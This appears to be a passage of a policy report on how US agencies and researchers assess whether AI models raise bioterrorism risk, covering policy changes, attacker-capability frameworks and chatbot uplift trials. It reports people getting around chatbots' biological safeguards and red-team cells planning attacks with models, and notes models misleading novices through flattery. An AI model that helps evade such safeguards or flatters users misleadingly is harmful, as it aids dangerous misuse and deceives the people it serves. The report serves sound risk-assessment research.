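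The committee did not estimate who might attack or how likely an attack was. Because the committee had no access to classified information, the National Academies described the study as "not intended to be a threat assessment". They also advised readers to distinguish capability from intent, so that officials would not restrict useful research unnecessarily. The study excluded general chatbots, so it could not answer how much a chatbot would help a novice, a question that worried many people in 2023.

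### Who held the task after the order

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. DHS had already delivered its report. The National Academies finished their study with money from the Defense Department and the Army Research Office, and the news release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced it that March. But the revocation removed the order's legal basis for requiring annual stress tests of DNA screening.

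Model testing had already begun to move away from DHS under Biden. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, he told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models, including tests of their ability to speed up the development of biological weapons. He told the Energy Department, DHS and the institute to jointly plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, was also to set up a pilot project with the staff and facilities for classified tests. DHS thus became one of several participants in testing, with the Energy Department responsible for the test site.

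The Trump administration kept the Commerce Department's role, and in June 2025 the department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House chose CAISI to lead evaluations of the most capable models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had CBRN expertise. It also wanted recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers.

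Biological weapons were a central subject of section 4.4 of Biden's order, but Trump's later Executive Order 14409 is mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service places Trump's order within a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from threats such as cyberattacks.

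By late 2026 the federal government was dealing with AI and biological risk mainly through rules on laboratory research and DNA. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two new policies. The first, published in July 2026, restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, including those that began with a computer design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building an AI model that designs organisms, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

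The second, published on November 5, 2026, requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, has to write the standards and test procedures. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. DNA screening is the part of section 4.4 with the clearest successor. It also depends least on a risk estimate, because an official can justify checking DNA orders without knowing how likely an attack is.

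Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI, so much of the assessment falls to the developers. They can see some attempts to get around their safeguards, information that neither DHS nor the National Academies had in 2024. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had circumvented biological safeguards on its models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. Records of such attempts could help estimate how often people try to get around safeguards, but are little help in estimating how many of those people are dangerous.

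The DHS office that wrote the 2024 report no longer exists. Congress created it in 2018 by merging an office for nuclear detection with one for health affairs (the law is on govinfo). Its legal authority was due for renewal in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul used procedural manoeuvres to block the renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. The office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was preparing to close it.

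In the homeland security spending law for 2026, Congress agreed to dismantle the office. Legis1 counts this as the administration's one major win in a law that otherwise rejected many of its proposals. Coyle (2026) writes in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that Congress spread the office's staff, money and functions across the department. Training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and radiation scanners went to Customs and Border Protection. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary. Coyle thinks some of these moves make sense but that the work will lose influence within DHS. That seems likely, since a coordinator has less rank and no office of comparable size. He does not say who took over the office's work on AI.

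### Evidence that the methods travelled

The clearest continuity is in the mandates, since Biden gave the evaluation to DHS, which Bush had made responsible for assessing biological and other CBRN threats. Biden also involved the Energy Department and the National Academies. But section 4.4 does not mention Bush's directives or the BTRA, so the order gave DHS a similar task without telling it to use the old method. The CWMD office had no obvious claim to that method either, because Battelle had built the BTRA for NBACC, which was not one of the two offices that Congress merged in 2018 to create it.

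The best evidence of a plan to connect bioterrorism risk assessment with AI comes from a DHS spokesperson's statement to Nextgov in June 2024. The spokesperson said the CWMD office would "integrate AI analysis into established threat and risk assessments", as well as into planning and purchasing. Those assessments presumably included the BTRA or its successors, but the spokesperson did not name them. The statement described future work, and Congress dismantled the office two years later.

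DHS also tried to fit AI into existing biodefence policy. According to FedScoop, it recommended adding AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy and to three presidential memoranda, which cover biological threats, food and agriculture, and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. S. 4363, a Senate bill that the Congressional Research Service discusses among the options for dealing with AI, proposed that the next federal biodefence threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology. If Congress passed a similar bill, the law would link an existing assessment to this newer technology, which Biden's order did not do.

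The committee's membership links the AI study to a different predecessor, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 National Academies study of which new biological capabilities deserved most concern. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who had chaired the 2018 study, co-chaired the one on AI. Two others among the new committee's twelve members, Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University and Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had also worked on the 2018 study. The National Academies' published biographies do not connect any of the twelve with the 2006–2008 review of the BTRA.

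Some members also worked for AI developers. Heidi Howard was running the CBRN evaluations of language models at Google DeepMind, and Gronvall had spent about ten days in the spring of 2024 as an expert in research for OpenAI. Ideas could pass between biosecurity and the companies through these documented ties, but the ties do not show which ideas did.

Neither Gryphon Scientific nor RAND clearly connects the BTRA to AI, though both look like stronger candidates at first. Gryphon, a consulting firm, worked for the National Institutes of Health in 2015 and 2016, assessing the risks and benefits of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It later helped Anthropic test its chatbot for biological misuse. This links biological risk assessment to AI, but it does not lead back to the BTRA. RAND, a research institute with decades of work on terrorism, ran one of the first trials of chatbots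 in attack planning. RAND is so large that its work in both fields is weak evidence of a link unless the same staff or the same written method appears in both.

The third candidate is the national laboratories, which are linked to the BTRA through the contractor Battelle. Battelle built the BTRA and has managed the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the Energy Department since 1965. Biden chose the same department to host classified AI tests. Showing that the laboratory inherited the BTRA's methods would require evidence that its AI testers used Battelle's earlier work on the BTRA.

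The strongest evidence of reuse is in the citations, which again lead to the 2018 study. The committee on AI openly adopted that study's framework, in which assessors consider four factors: how usable a technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what the people involved would need, and how well others could prevent or limit the harm. Assessors compare levels of concern in words rather than multiplying probabilities. The committee intended readers to combine its findings on AI tools with the framework's other factors in a full risk assessment.

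*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024), a direct response to Biden's order, made a similar proposal before the committee held its first public meeting. Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggested that assessors list the organisms of interest, find the AI tools that could help engineer them, judge how each tool affects the four factors, and then revise the levels of concern in the 2018 study. He thanked Gronvall for her comments on the paper, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.

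Walsh also set out a numerical method that looks much more like the BTRA. He describes risk as a set of scenarios with probabilities and consequences, divides an attack into five steps, multiplies their probabilities, and uses Monte Carlo simulation. But he does not cite the BTRA or its reviews. He takes the definition of risk from a 2018 Society for Risk Analysis publication and cites a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson for the idea of a chain of steps. Monte Carlo simulation is a standard tool in many sciences. On this evidence, his method resembles the BTRA but was not derived from it, probably because both draw on general risk analysis.

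The same goes for the "pathway defeat" that Callahan described to Nover, in which officials try to stop an attacker at an early or later step. An event tree also divides an attack into steps, but most thinking about preventing crime or accidents breaks events into steps too. The comparison of risk with and without AI resembles the baseline in the DHS glossary, though anyone measuring the effect of a new technology has to make a similar comparison.

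An assessor can repeat a fault of the BTRA without having read about it, and can also notice the fault independently. Walsh warns that a scenario's probability and consequence are not independent, since a more harmful strain may be harder to get and may also provoke a stronger public health response. The National Academies had made a related objection in 2010, when they told DHS not to simply multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence when assessing terrorism risk. Walsh reached his objection by working through the example of an attack on a salad bar.

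## Describing the attacker by capability and intent

To judge whether a chatbot makes a biological attack more likely, an assessor must decide whom it might help. A virologist needs less help than a student, and almost nobody at any skill level would attempt an attack. Assessors usually describe attackers by capability, which is what a person or group can do, and intent, which is what they want or plan to do. On this view, a threat exists only where the same actor has both.

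### Where the formula came from

Analysts often write the idea as "threat equals capability times intent". *The origin of threat assessment*, a blog post by Greenhough, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, traces the formula to what appears to be its original source, a 1958 article by the American political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent".

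Singer's formula describes how threatening one government looks to another, which is narrower than the way people use it now. He was writing about disarmament and wanted governments to hand their weapons to the United Nations. Because the formula is a product, perceived threat falls to zero if either estimated capability or estimated intent does, so a government can reassure a rival by giving up its weapons or by convincing the rival that it means no harm. Later users dropped the words "perception" and "estimated" and used the formula to describe how dangerous somebody is, rather than what governments believe.

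The idea of capability is probably older than the formula. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper for US intelligence officers, Smith recalls that the newly founded CIA had no doctrine of its own and borrowed one from the armed forces. Military intelligence officers gave their commanders a list of "enemy capabilities", meaning everything the enemy was physically able to do that would affect the commander's mission. Smith thought analysts could draw up such a list fairly systematically, but that predicting what a country would actually do depended on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck".

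Strict military teaching forbade officers to leave a capability off the list just because its use seemed unlikely. The CIA could not follow this rule, since any large country can do a vast number of things. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, but that would have served no British purpose. Smith allowed analysts to omit an action if it conflicted with a country's aims, if its rulers could not bring themselves to do it, or if they stood to lose more than they gained. He also warned that such judgements often fail, because analysts can rarely establish that a country is politically or psychologically unable to do something, though they can usually establish that it is physically unable. Few analysts expected Tito, the communist leader of Yugoslavia, to turn against Stalin.

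DHS also uses the terms capability and intent in its 2010 glossary, and describes them as the two elements that analysts commonly consider when they estimate the likelihood of a terrorist attack. It defines capability as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective", and an adversary's capability as the ability to attack with a particular method. A group that can build bombs may therefore have no biological capability.

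The department did not always tie threats to intent, since its general definition of a threat, which FEMA reproduces, includes natural occurrences that could cause harm. Nothing in the glossary's account of its sources suggests that DHS took the pairing of capability and intent from Singer. DHS collected terms from its own offices and from homeland security policy, then checked them against Canadian, Australian and international glossaries of risk management. It probably took the pairing from common usage among intelligence analysts.

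### Tiers of attacker in AI assessments

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its guidance for developers, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names an actor who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The developer should then estimate the likelihood and impact of that harm, considering the actors' motivations, willingness and capacity, how many such actors there may be, and what other tools they already have. One model capability can require several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would use it differently.

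*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) draws on NIST's criteria to sort biological attackers into five tiers. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy.

| Tier | People and training | Facilities | Budget | Tie to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
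| Highly skilled individuals | One to five people with relevant PhDs | Possibly a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million | None specified |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant PhDs | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion | Plausible |
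| Highly capable group | World-class team from industry and universities | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion | Likely |

The tiers overlap, and real attackers do not always fit them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, which puts its budget in both the third and fourth tiers. The Soviet biological weapons programme cost an estimated $35 billion, which is above the top tier's range. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of mailing the anthrax letters, counts as a lone individual, but he worked in a US Army laboratory. The same difficulty arises in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, which grades computer attackers by capability, intent and targeting and notes that many show a mixture of levels.

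Righetti estimates the risk only for the two tiers of individuals, and only for attacks meant to start an epidemic. He chose individuals partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. He treats AI as a change in the attacker's capability. Such attackers must identify a suitable virus, acquire the laboratory skills to make it, and plan the operation without being caught. For each of these steps, he asks what an AI system would have to do to make it easier.

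AI can change capability by spreading existing skills to more people or by enabling the most skilled people to do something new. Righetti focuses on the first, so he regards his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

AI policy has concentrated on novices too. In Executive Order 14110, Biden defined the models of concern partly by whether they could lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a 2024 trial in which OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates to represent different types of attacker.

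It is unclear whether these tiers came from bioterrorism assessment. Righetti's use of NIST's work is documented, but NIST may have taken its categories from computer security. NIST suggests that developers also consult its general guide to risk assessment for information systems, which rates hostile actors by capability, intent and targeting, as Bodeau and colleagues do. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) comments on the threat profiles in an earlier NIST draft, but this does not show where the categories came from.

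Righetti's link to the BTRA is more direct. He cites the National Research Council's 2008 review of it in a passage on whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism. From that literature he takes the advice to keep models simple and to consult a representative range of experts. He also thanks Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon Scientific, for discussions. These links concern how to build an estimate and do not show that the five tiers came from DHS.

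### Grading concern without probabilities

The National Academies took a different approach in their 2018 report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Its committee started from things that people might do with the new technology, such as making an existing virus more dangerous, and judged how much concern each deserved. Each of its four factors has several components:

- Usability of the technology covers how easy the technology is to use and how fast it is developing.
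- Usability as a weapon covers whether an attacker could produce and deliver the result, and how much harm it would do.
- Requirements of actors covers the expertise, resources and organisation that an attacker would need.
- Potential for mitigation covers how well others could prevent an attack, recognise it and limit the damage.

The committee rated each factor in words, from low to high, and combined the ratings into a relative level of concern for each activity. It gave no probability that anyone would attack. Only one factor, the requirements of actors, describes the attacker. For that factor, the committee asked what any attacker would need, whereas Righetti first sorts attackers into types and then asks what each type could do.

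None of the four factors measures intent. The committee therefore did not have to invent a rate of terrorist attacks, the step that made the BTRA so vulnerable to criticism. But an activity that many people could carry out but nobody wants to would still rank high, so an official with a limited budget would have to judge intent separately, probably without writing the judgement down.

Walsh proposed reusing the framework for AI before the National Academies did so in 2025. Walsh noted that the 2018 report already lists nine traits of viruses and eight of bacteria that someone might alter, so assessors could ask which of them AI tools now make easier to engineer. The answers would show which activities had become more worrying relative to the others, but not whether total risk had risen.

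Walsh also graded the steps of an attack by an unskilled person, using his own judgement and calling the grades notional. For each step, he rated the time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards as low, medium or high, and then rated the chance of success. He gave a low chance of success to acquiring the material, which he rated medium for safeguards and low for everything else, but a medium chance to delivering the weapon, which he rated high for cost, knowledge and safeguards. He may have had good reasons, since a single safeguard can be decisive, but the approach has no rule for combining the grades, so a reader cannot tell whether he made a mistake.

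Grades such as "low" and "medium" are also coarse. Walsh expected a worrying AI tool to raise a step's grade from "low" to "medium" or "high". But if "low" covers every probability below 10%, a tool could make a step five times as likely, from 1% to 5%, without changing its grade.

### Measured capability, assumed intent

Developers can test how well volunteers perform with and without a chatbot, but they have no similar test for the wish to kill. Intelligence analysts usually judge intent from behaviour, and *Study in Indications Methodology*, a paper on warning of military attack, acknowledges that this relies heavily on inference. A state preparing for war usually moves troops and supplies, which analysts can observe, but a single person at home may do nothing unusual until very late.

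AI risk assessors therefore tend either to leave intent out or to assume a fixed rate of attempts. If the rate is fixed, a model that doubles the number of capable people also doubles the number of capable attempts, so a test of capability can seem to measure risk. NIST warns against this reading because harm usually depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with, and because developers often cannot reproduce a real attacker's resources, time and expertise.

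A fixed rate of attempts also ignores people who might try an attack if it became easier. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. To account for new attempts, he assumes that AI doubles the rate among people without a biology PhD but leaves it unchanged among those with one.

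The DHS glossary counts fences and checkpoints as deterrents because they reduce an adversary's confidence of success. A chatbot that increases that confidence would have the opposite effect, even if its advice were wrong. More people might then attempt attacks without any more of them succeeding. In that case, a volunteer trial would show no uplift, but the police would still have more plots to investigate.

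Intent can also increase capability. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted biological and chemical weapons enough to recruit scientists and spend tens of millions of dollars. An undergraduate who volunteers for a trial of AI help with lab work has no comparable reason to continue after a month of failed experiments, so the average volunteer's results may be a poor guide to what the few people who would really try could do. Trials could underestimate or overestimate these people, who may be more persistent than the volunteers but also more isolated or less stable.

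An attacker may want to extract concessions rather than to kill. Righetti's list of possible harms includes threats made for this purpose, and he gives the example of a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia freed political prisoners. Such a person might need only enough capability to be believed.

### Skill that nobody writes down

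The tiers are based on degrees, facilities and money. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study biological weapons programmes, argue that these are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) both stress tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down.

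Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that experienced teams hold much of the skill needed to make biological weapons, and that this skill is lost when they break up. Secrecy makes this worse, because managers who separate teams for security stop them from learning from one another. She compares large state programmes with smaller covert ones and concludes that money and materials alone do not produce weapons. She estimates that South Africa spent $30 million, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion.

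Vogel argues that American analysts assessed the danger by following the spread of equipment and published data, and paid too little attention to how scientists work. One of her cases is the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus by American researchers, which many commentators took as proof that anyone could now make a virus from published information. Vogel found that the work depended on hands-on skills that the published article did not convey.

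Peppin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs, and that specialist training and well-equipped laboratories remain major barriers. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They reviewed studies of chatbots from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that those models posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now out of date, but the distinction between explaining an experiment and carrying it out still holds for newer models.

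Righetti replies that a novice may not know details that published instructions omit or what to do when an experiment fails, and may lack manual skill. An AI system could plausibly help with the first two problems, as a colleague or supervisor normally would. Righetti calls such a system an "AI Lab Coach" and cites tests of AI systems on virology problems by Götting and colleagues (2025). Manual skill still requires practice, but he reads the National Academies' 2018 report as finding that the necessary skills are hard but not impossible for someone with a bachelor's degree to acquire.

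Another reply, based on his numbers, is that the need for tacit knowledge can stop 99 out of 100 people in the less trained group and still leave that group with most of the people able to make a virus. He assumes that without AI, 20% of about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology could make one, compared with 1% of about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That is 30,000 PhDs and 200,000 graduates.

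But the 1% is an expert judgement, and a sceptic could reasonably set it much lower. After allowing for the difficulty of avoiding detection, Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. The top of this range is more than 17 times the bottom, so capability is also poorly measured.

Righetti agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that tacit knowledge is a barrier, and he consulted her, though he notes that this does not imply her endorsement. They differ over how much of a colleague's help a chatbot can replace. Her historical cases cannot settle this because nobody in them had a chatbot, and neither can planning exercises on paper, which stop before anyone needs manual skill. Trials of novices doing laboratory work are much better evidence, but they do not reproduce the secrecy and isolation of a real plot.

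### Two groups and three assumptions

Even if everybody agreed about capability, the answer would still depend on intent. In Righetti's main scenario, an AI system raises the share of PhDs who could make a virus from 20% to 40%, and the share of graduates from 1% to 11%. If he is right, the number of capable PhDs would rise from 30,000 to 60,000, and capable graduates from 200,000 to 2.2 million.

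The table applies three invented rates of intent to these numbers. Each rate is the chance that a capable person makes an attempt in a given year.

| Assumed intent | Capable attempts per 1,000 years without AI | With AI | Graduates' share of attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 1 in 10 million | 23 | 226 | 97% |
| PhDs: 1 in 1 million; graduates: 1 in 100 million | 32 | 82 | 27% |
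| As in the row above, but AI raises the graduates' rate to 1 in 10 million | 32 | 280 | 79% |

If PhDs and graduates are equally likely to try, AI increases the number of capable attempts almost tenfold. If PhDs are a hundred times as likely to try as graduates, the number rises only about two and a half times. If AI also makes graduates more willing, the number rises almost ninefold. A developer's capability tests would give the same results in all three cases.

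The assumption also affects which safeguard is worth having. Suppose a developer gives detailed answers about virology only to people who prove they are professional biologists, and the check works perfectly. If the two groups are equally likely to try, this prevents 200 of the 203 additional attempts. If PhDs are a hundred times as likely to try, it prevents only 20 of the 50, because the other 30 come from people who would pass the check.

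## Attack-planning exercises and uplift trials

Assessors who cannot observe attackers can ask other people to play the attackers' role. After 2001, US agencies did this mainly to collect ideas about what terrorists might try. Since 2023, researchers have run the exercise as an experiment, giving some participants a chatbot and comparing their results with those of the rest.

### Imagined plots and a working factory

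The 9/11 Commission blamed the government for a "failure of imagination". Afterwards, according to The New Republic's *Novel Approach*, DHS and various consulting firms invited officials, academics, thriller writers and self-described futurists to think like America's enemies. DHS had an office for this, the Analytic Red Cell (a red cell is a small team that plays the attacker). A typical session brought about 20 people to leased offices near Washington for a day, according to *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog's summary of a 2004 Washington Post article. They split into groups, each with a different question, such as what they would do if they were terrorists. Participants included philosophers, programmers and a pop musician.

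These sessions dealt with terrorism in general, and participants did not have to carry out their ideas. An idea could be vivid but impractical, and a session could not reveal what its participants had failed to think of. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the premise of such sessions. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), he recalls calling a similar DHS event "embarrassing". He attributed the September 11 attacks to failures within the FBI and some lucky breaks, not to a lack of imagination.

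In July 2003, Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department research centre, ran a more structured game over three days. Two red teams played terrorist cells planning attacks on the Washington subway, one with radioactive material and one with a biological agent. Two "black teams" played the intelligence services trying to work out what the cells were planning. The organisers wanted detailed plots to feed into a proposed computer system. Sandia's *Red Gaming in Support of the War on Terrorism* (2004) calls the game a success because the experts supplied such plots, regardless of whether the plots would have worked.

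The Defense Department had already tried a more physical test in 1997, when it began a secret project to imitate the hidden weapons programme of a hostile state or terrorist group, according to *Nevada Test Site*, a GlobalSecurity reference page. In Project BACUS, staff used commercially available equipment to set up a small production plant in an unused building and made a harmless substitute for anthrax. An official told AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) that they wanted to know how difficult and costly such a plant would be to build, and whether outsiders could detect its "signatures".

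The New York Times revealed the project on September 4, 2001, a week before the 9/11 attacks. emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes the newspaper's claim that the plant could have made enough lethal microbes "to wipe out entire cities". That claim is about what the equipment could produce. The Pentagon's team had a guarded site and did not have to obtain a dangerous strain or hide from the police. BACUS was much better evidence that a small plant was feasible than a day of brainstorming, but a single build by government staff could not show how often amateurs would succeed.

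### Plans with and without a chatbot

An early test of chatbots followed the pattern of the older attack-planning exercises. Soice and colleagues asked three groups of three or four students with no scientific training to plan a biological attack using chatbots, and concluded that the technology would give many people access to agents that could cause a pandemic. Peppin and colleagues point out that the study had no baseline group doing the same work with only a search engine.

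RAND researchers began in much the same way, with an October 2023 interim report that gave examples of worrying advice from chatbots and left the practical effect to future research, according to the summary reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), compared teams that had a chatbot with teams that did not, to measure how much the chatbot's answers helped.

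RAND formed 12 red cells of three people, usually a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew chatbots. Each cell wrote an operational plan for one of four fictional attackers: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots) that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random.

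Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They submitted provisional scores and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score spoke first and the one who had given the highest spoke second, and then everyone scored it again. RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, which penalises plans that are weak on one side. A plan with scores of 4 and 9 gets 6, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5.

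| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, cells with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than cells without one. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The judges rated none of the plans satisfactory.

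RAND also ran three extra cells outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, came first with 5.24. But only four judges scored that plan, without the joint discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Based on the chat logs, the cell appeared to have done well by reading the scientific literature carefully, with little help from the chatbot. The best and worst of the 15 plans were almost four points apart, so who was in a cell mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot.

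LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet. RAND was therefore testing the models together with their safeguards. That is a sensible way to test a product on sale in 2023, but it shows little about what the same model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

On January 31, 2024, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the less experienced group used the ordinary one. Each participant worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages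 from the idea for an attack to the release of an agent.

Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and the marking scheme. One of its specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the scores. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift". It cautioned that chatbots write long answers, so some of the gain in completeness might come from people writing down more of what they had found.

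Experts gained more than students, but OpenAI could not tell whether expertise was the reason, because the experts also had the unrestricted model. Some of the students with GPT-4 spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals. Researchers would have to give both groups the same model to learn what expertise adds.

AI companies have since published further tests in the technical reports that accompany new models, often in much less detail. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 in 2024, but Peppin and colleagues could not find out how many people took part or whether the result was statistically significant. By early 2026, Google and Anthropic were asking experts to try to get help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with designing, producing and releasing a biological weapon. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the models sped up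 research for experts but confused and misled novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging strategy badly. Anthropic acknowledged it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

Peppin and colleagues also noticed that the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies all involved Gryphon Scientific. Two of RAND's eight judges worked there, and the firm's head, Rocco Casagrande, co-wrote OpenAI's report. The three studies are therefore less independent than they look. The 2006 BTRA had a similar weakness, because most of the specialists who supplied its probabilities worked for Battelle. In both cases, this is probably because few people know the subject and are allowed to work on it.

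### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in which participants did the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. Luca Righetti, who wrote the estimate of how many people could make a virus, was a senior author of the paper.

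The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. After a training session on chatbots, all participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them how to do the experiments or which materials to choose. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

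Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks (p = 0.759).

Results on the separate tasks were more mixed. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. Both groups did badly at assembling DNA. Chatbot users placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right things because the chatbots often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

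More than half of the novices without a chatbot managed to grow cells on their own. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a colleague at the bench. The result suggests that the need for tacit knowledge may not reliably keep novices out. However, more than 90% of the participants in each group failed to complete the sequence.

Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots helped, while people without them became more convinced that they would have. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available from the start, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.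 The novices may also have needed more practice with chatbots, though those who used them more did no better at growing cells.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which had to approve publication. The main result was convenient for the Forum. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the trial's advance registration and blind assessment make its results harder to distort.

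### What "no significant difference" leaves open

All three trials found no significant difference on their main measures. Chance could explain the gaps, but the chatbots may still have made a difference. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. A small trial can lack the power to detect even a large effect, particularly when few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for much higher success rates than they saw.

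| Completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the planned rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With five successes in the internet group, a standard test would have required 13 in the chatbot group for a significant result at the 5% level. Chatbots could therefore have doubled successes from 5 to 10 without producing a significant result.

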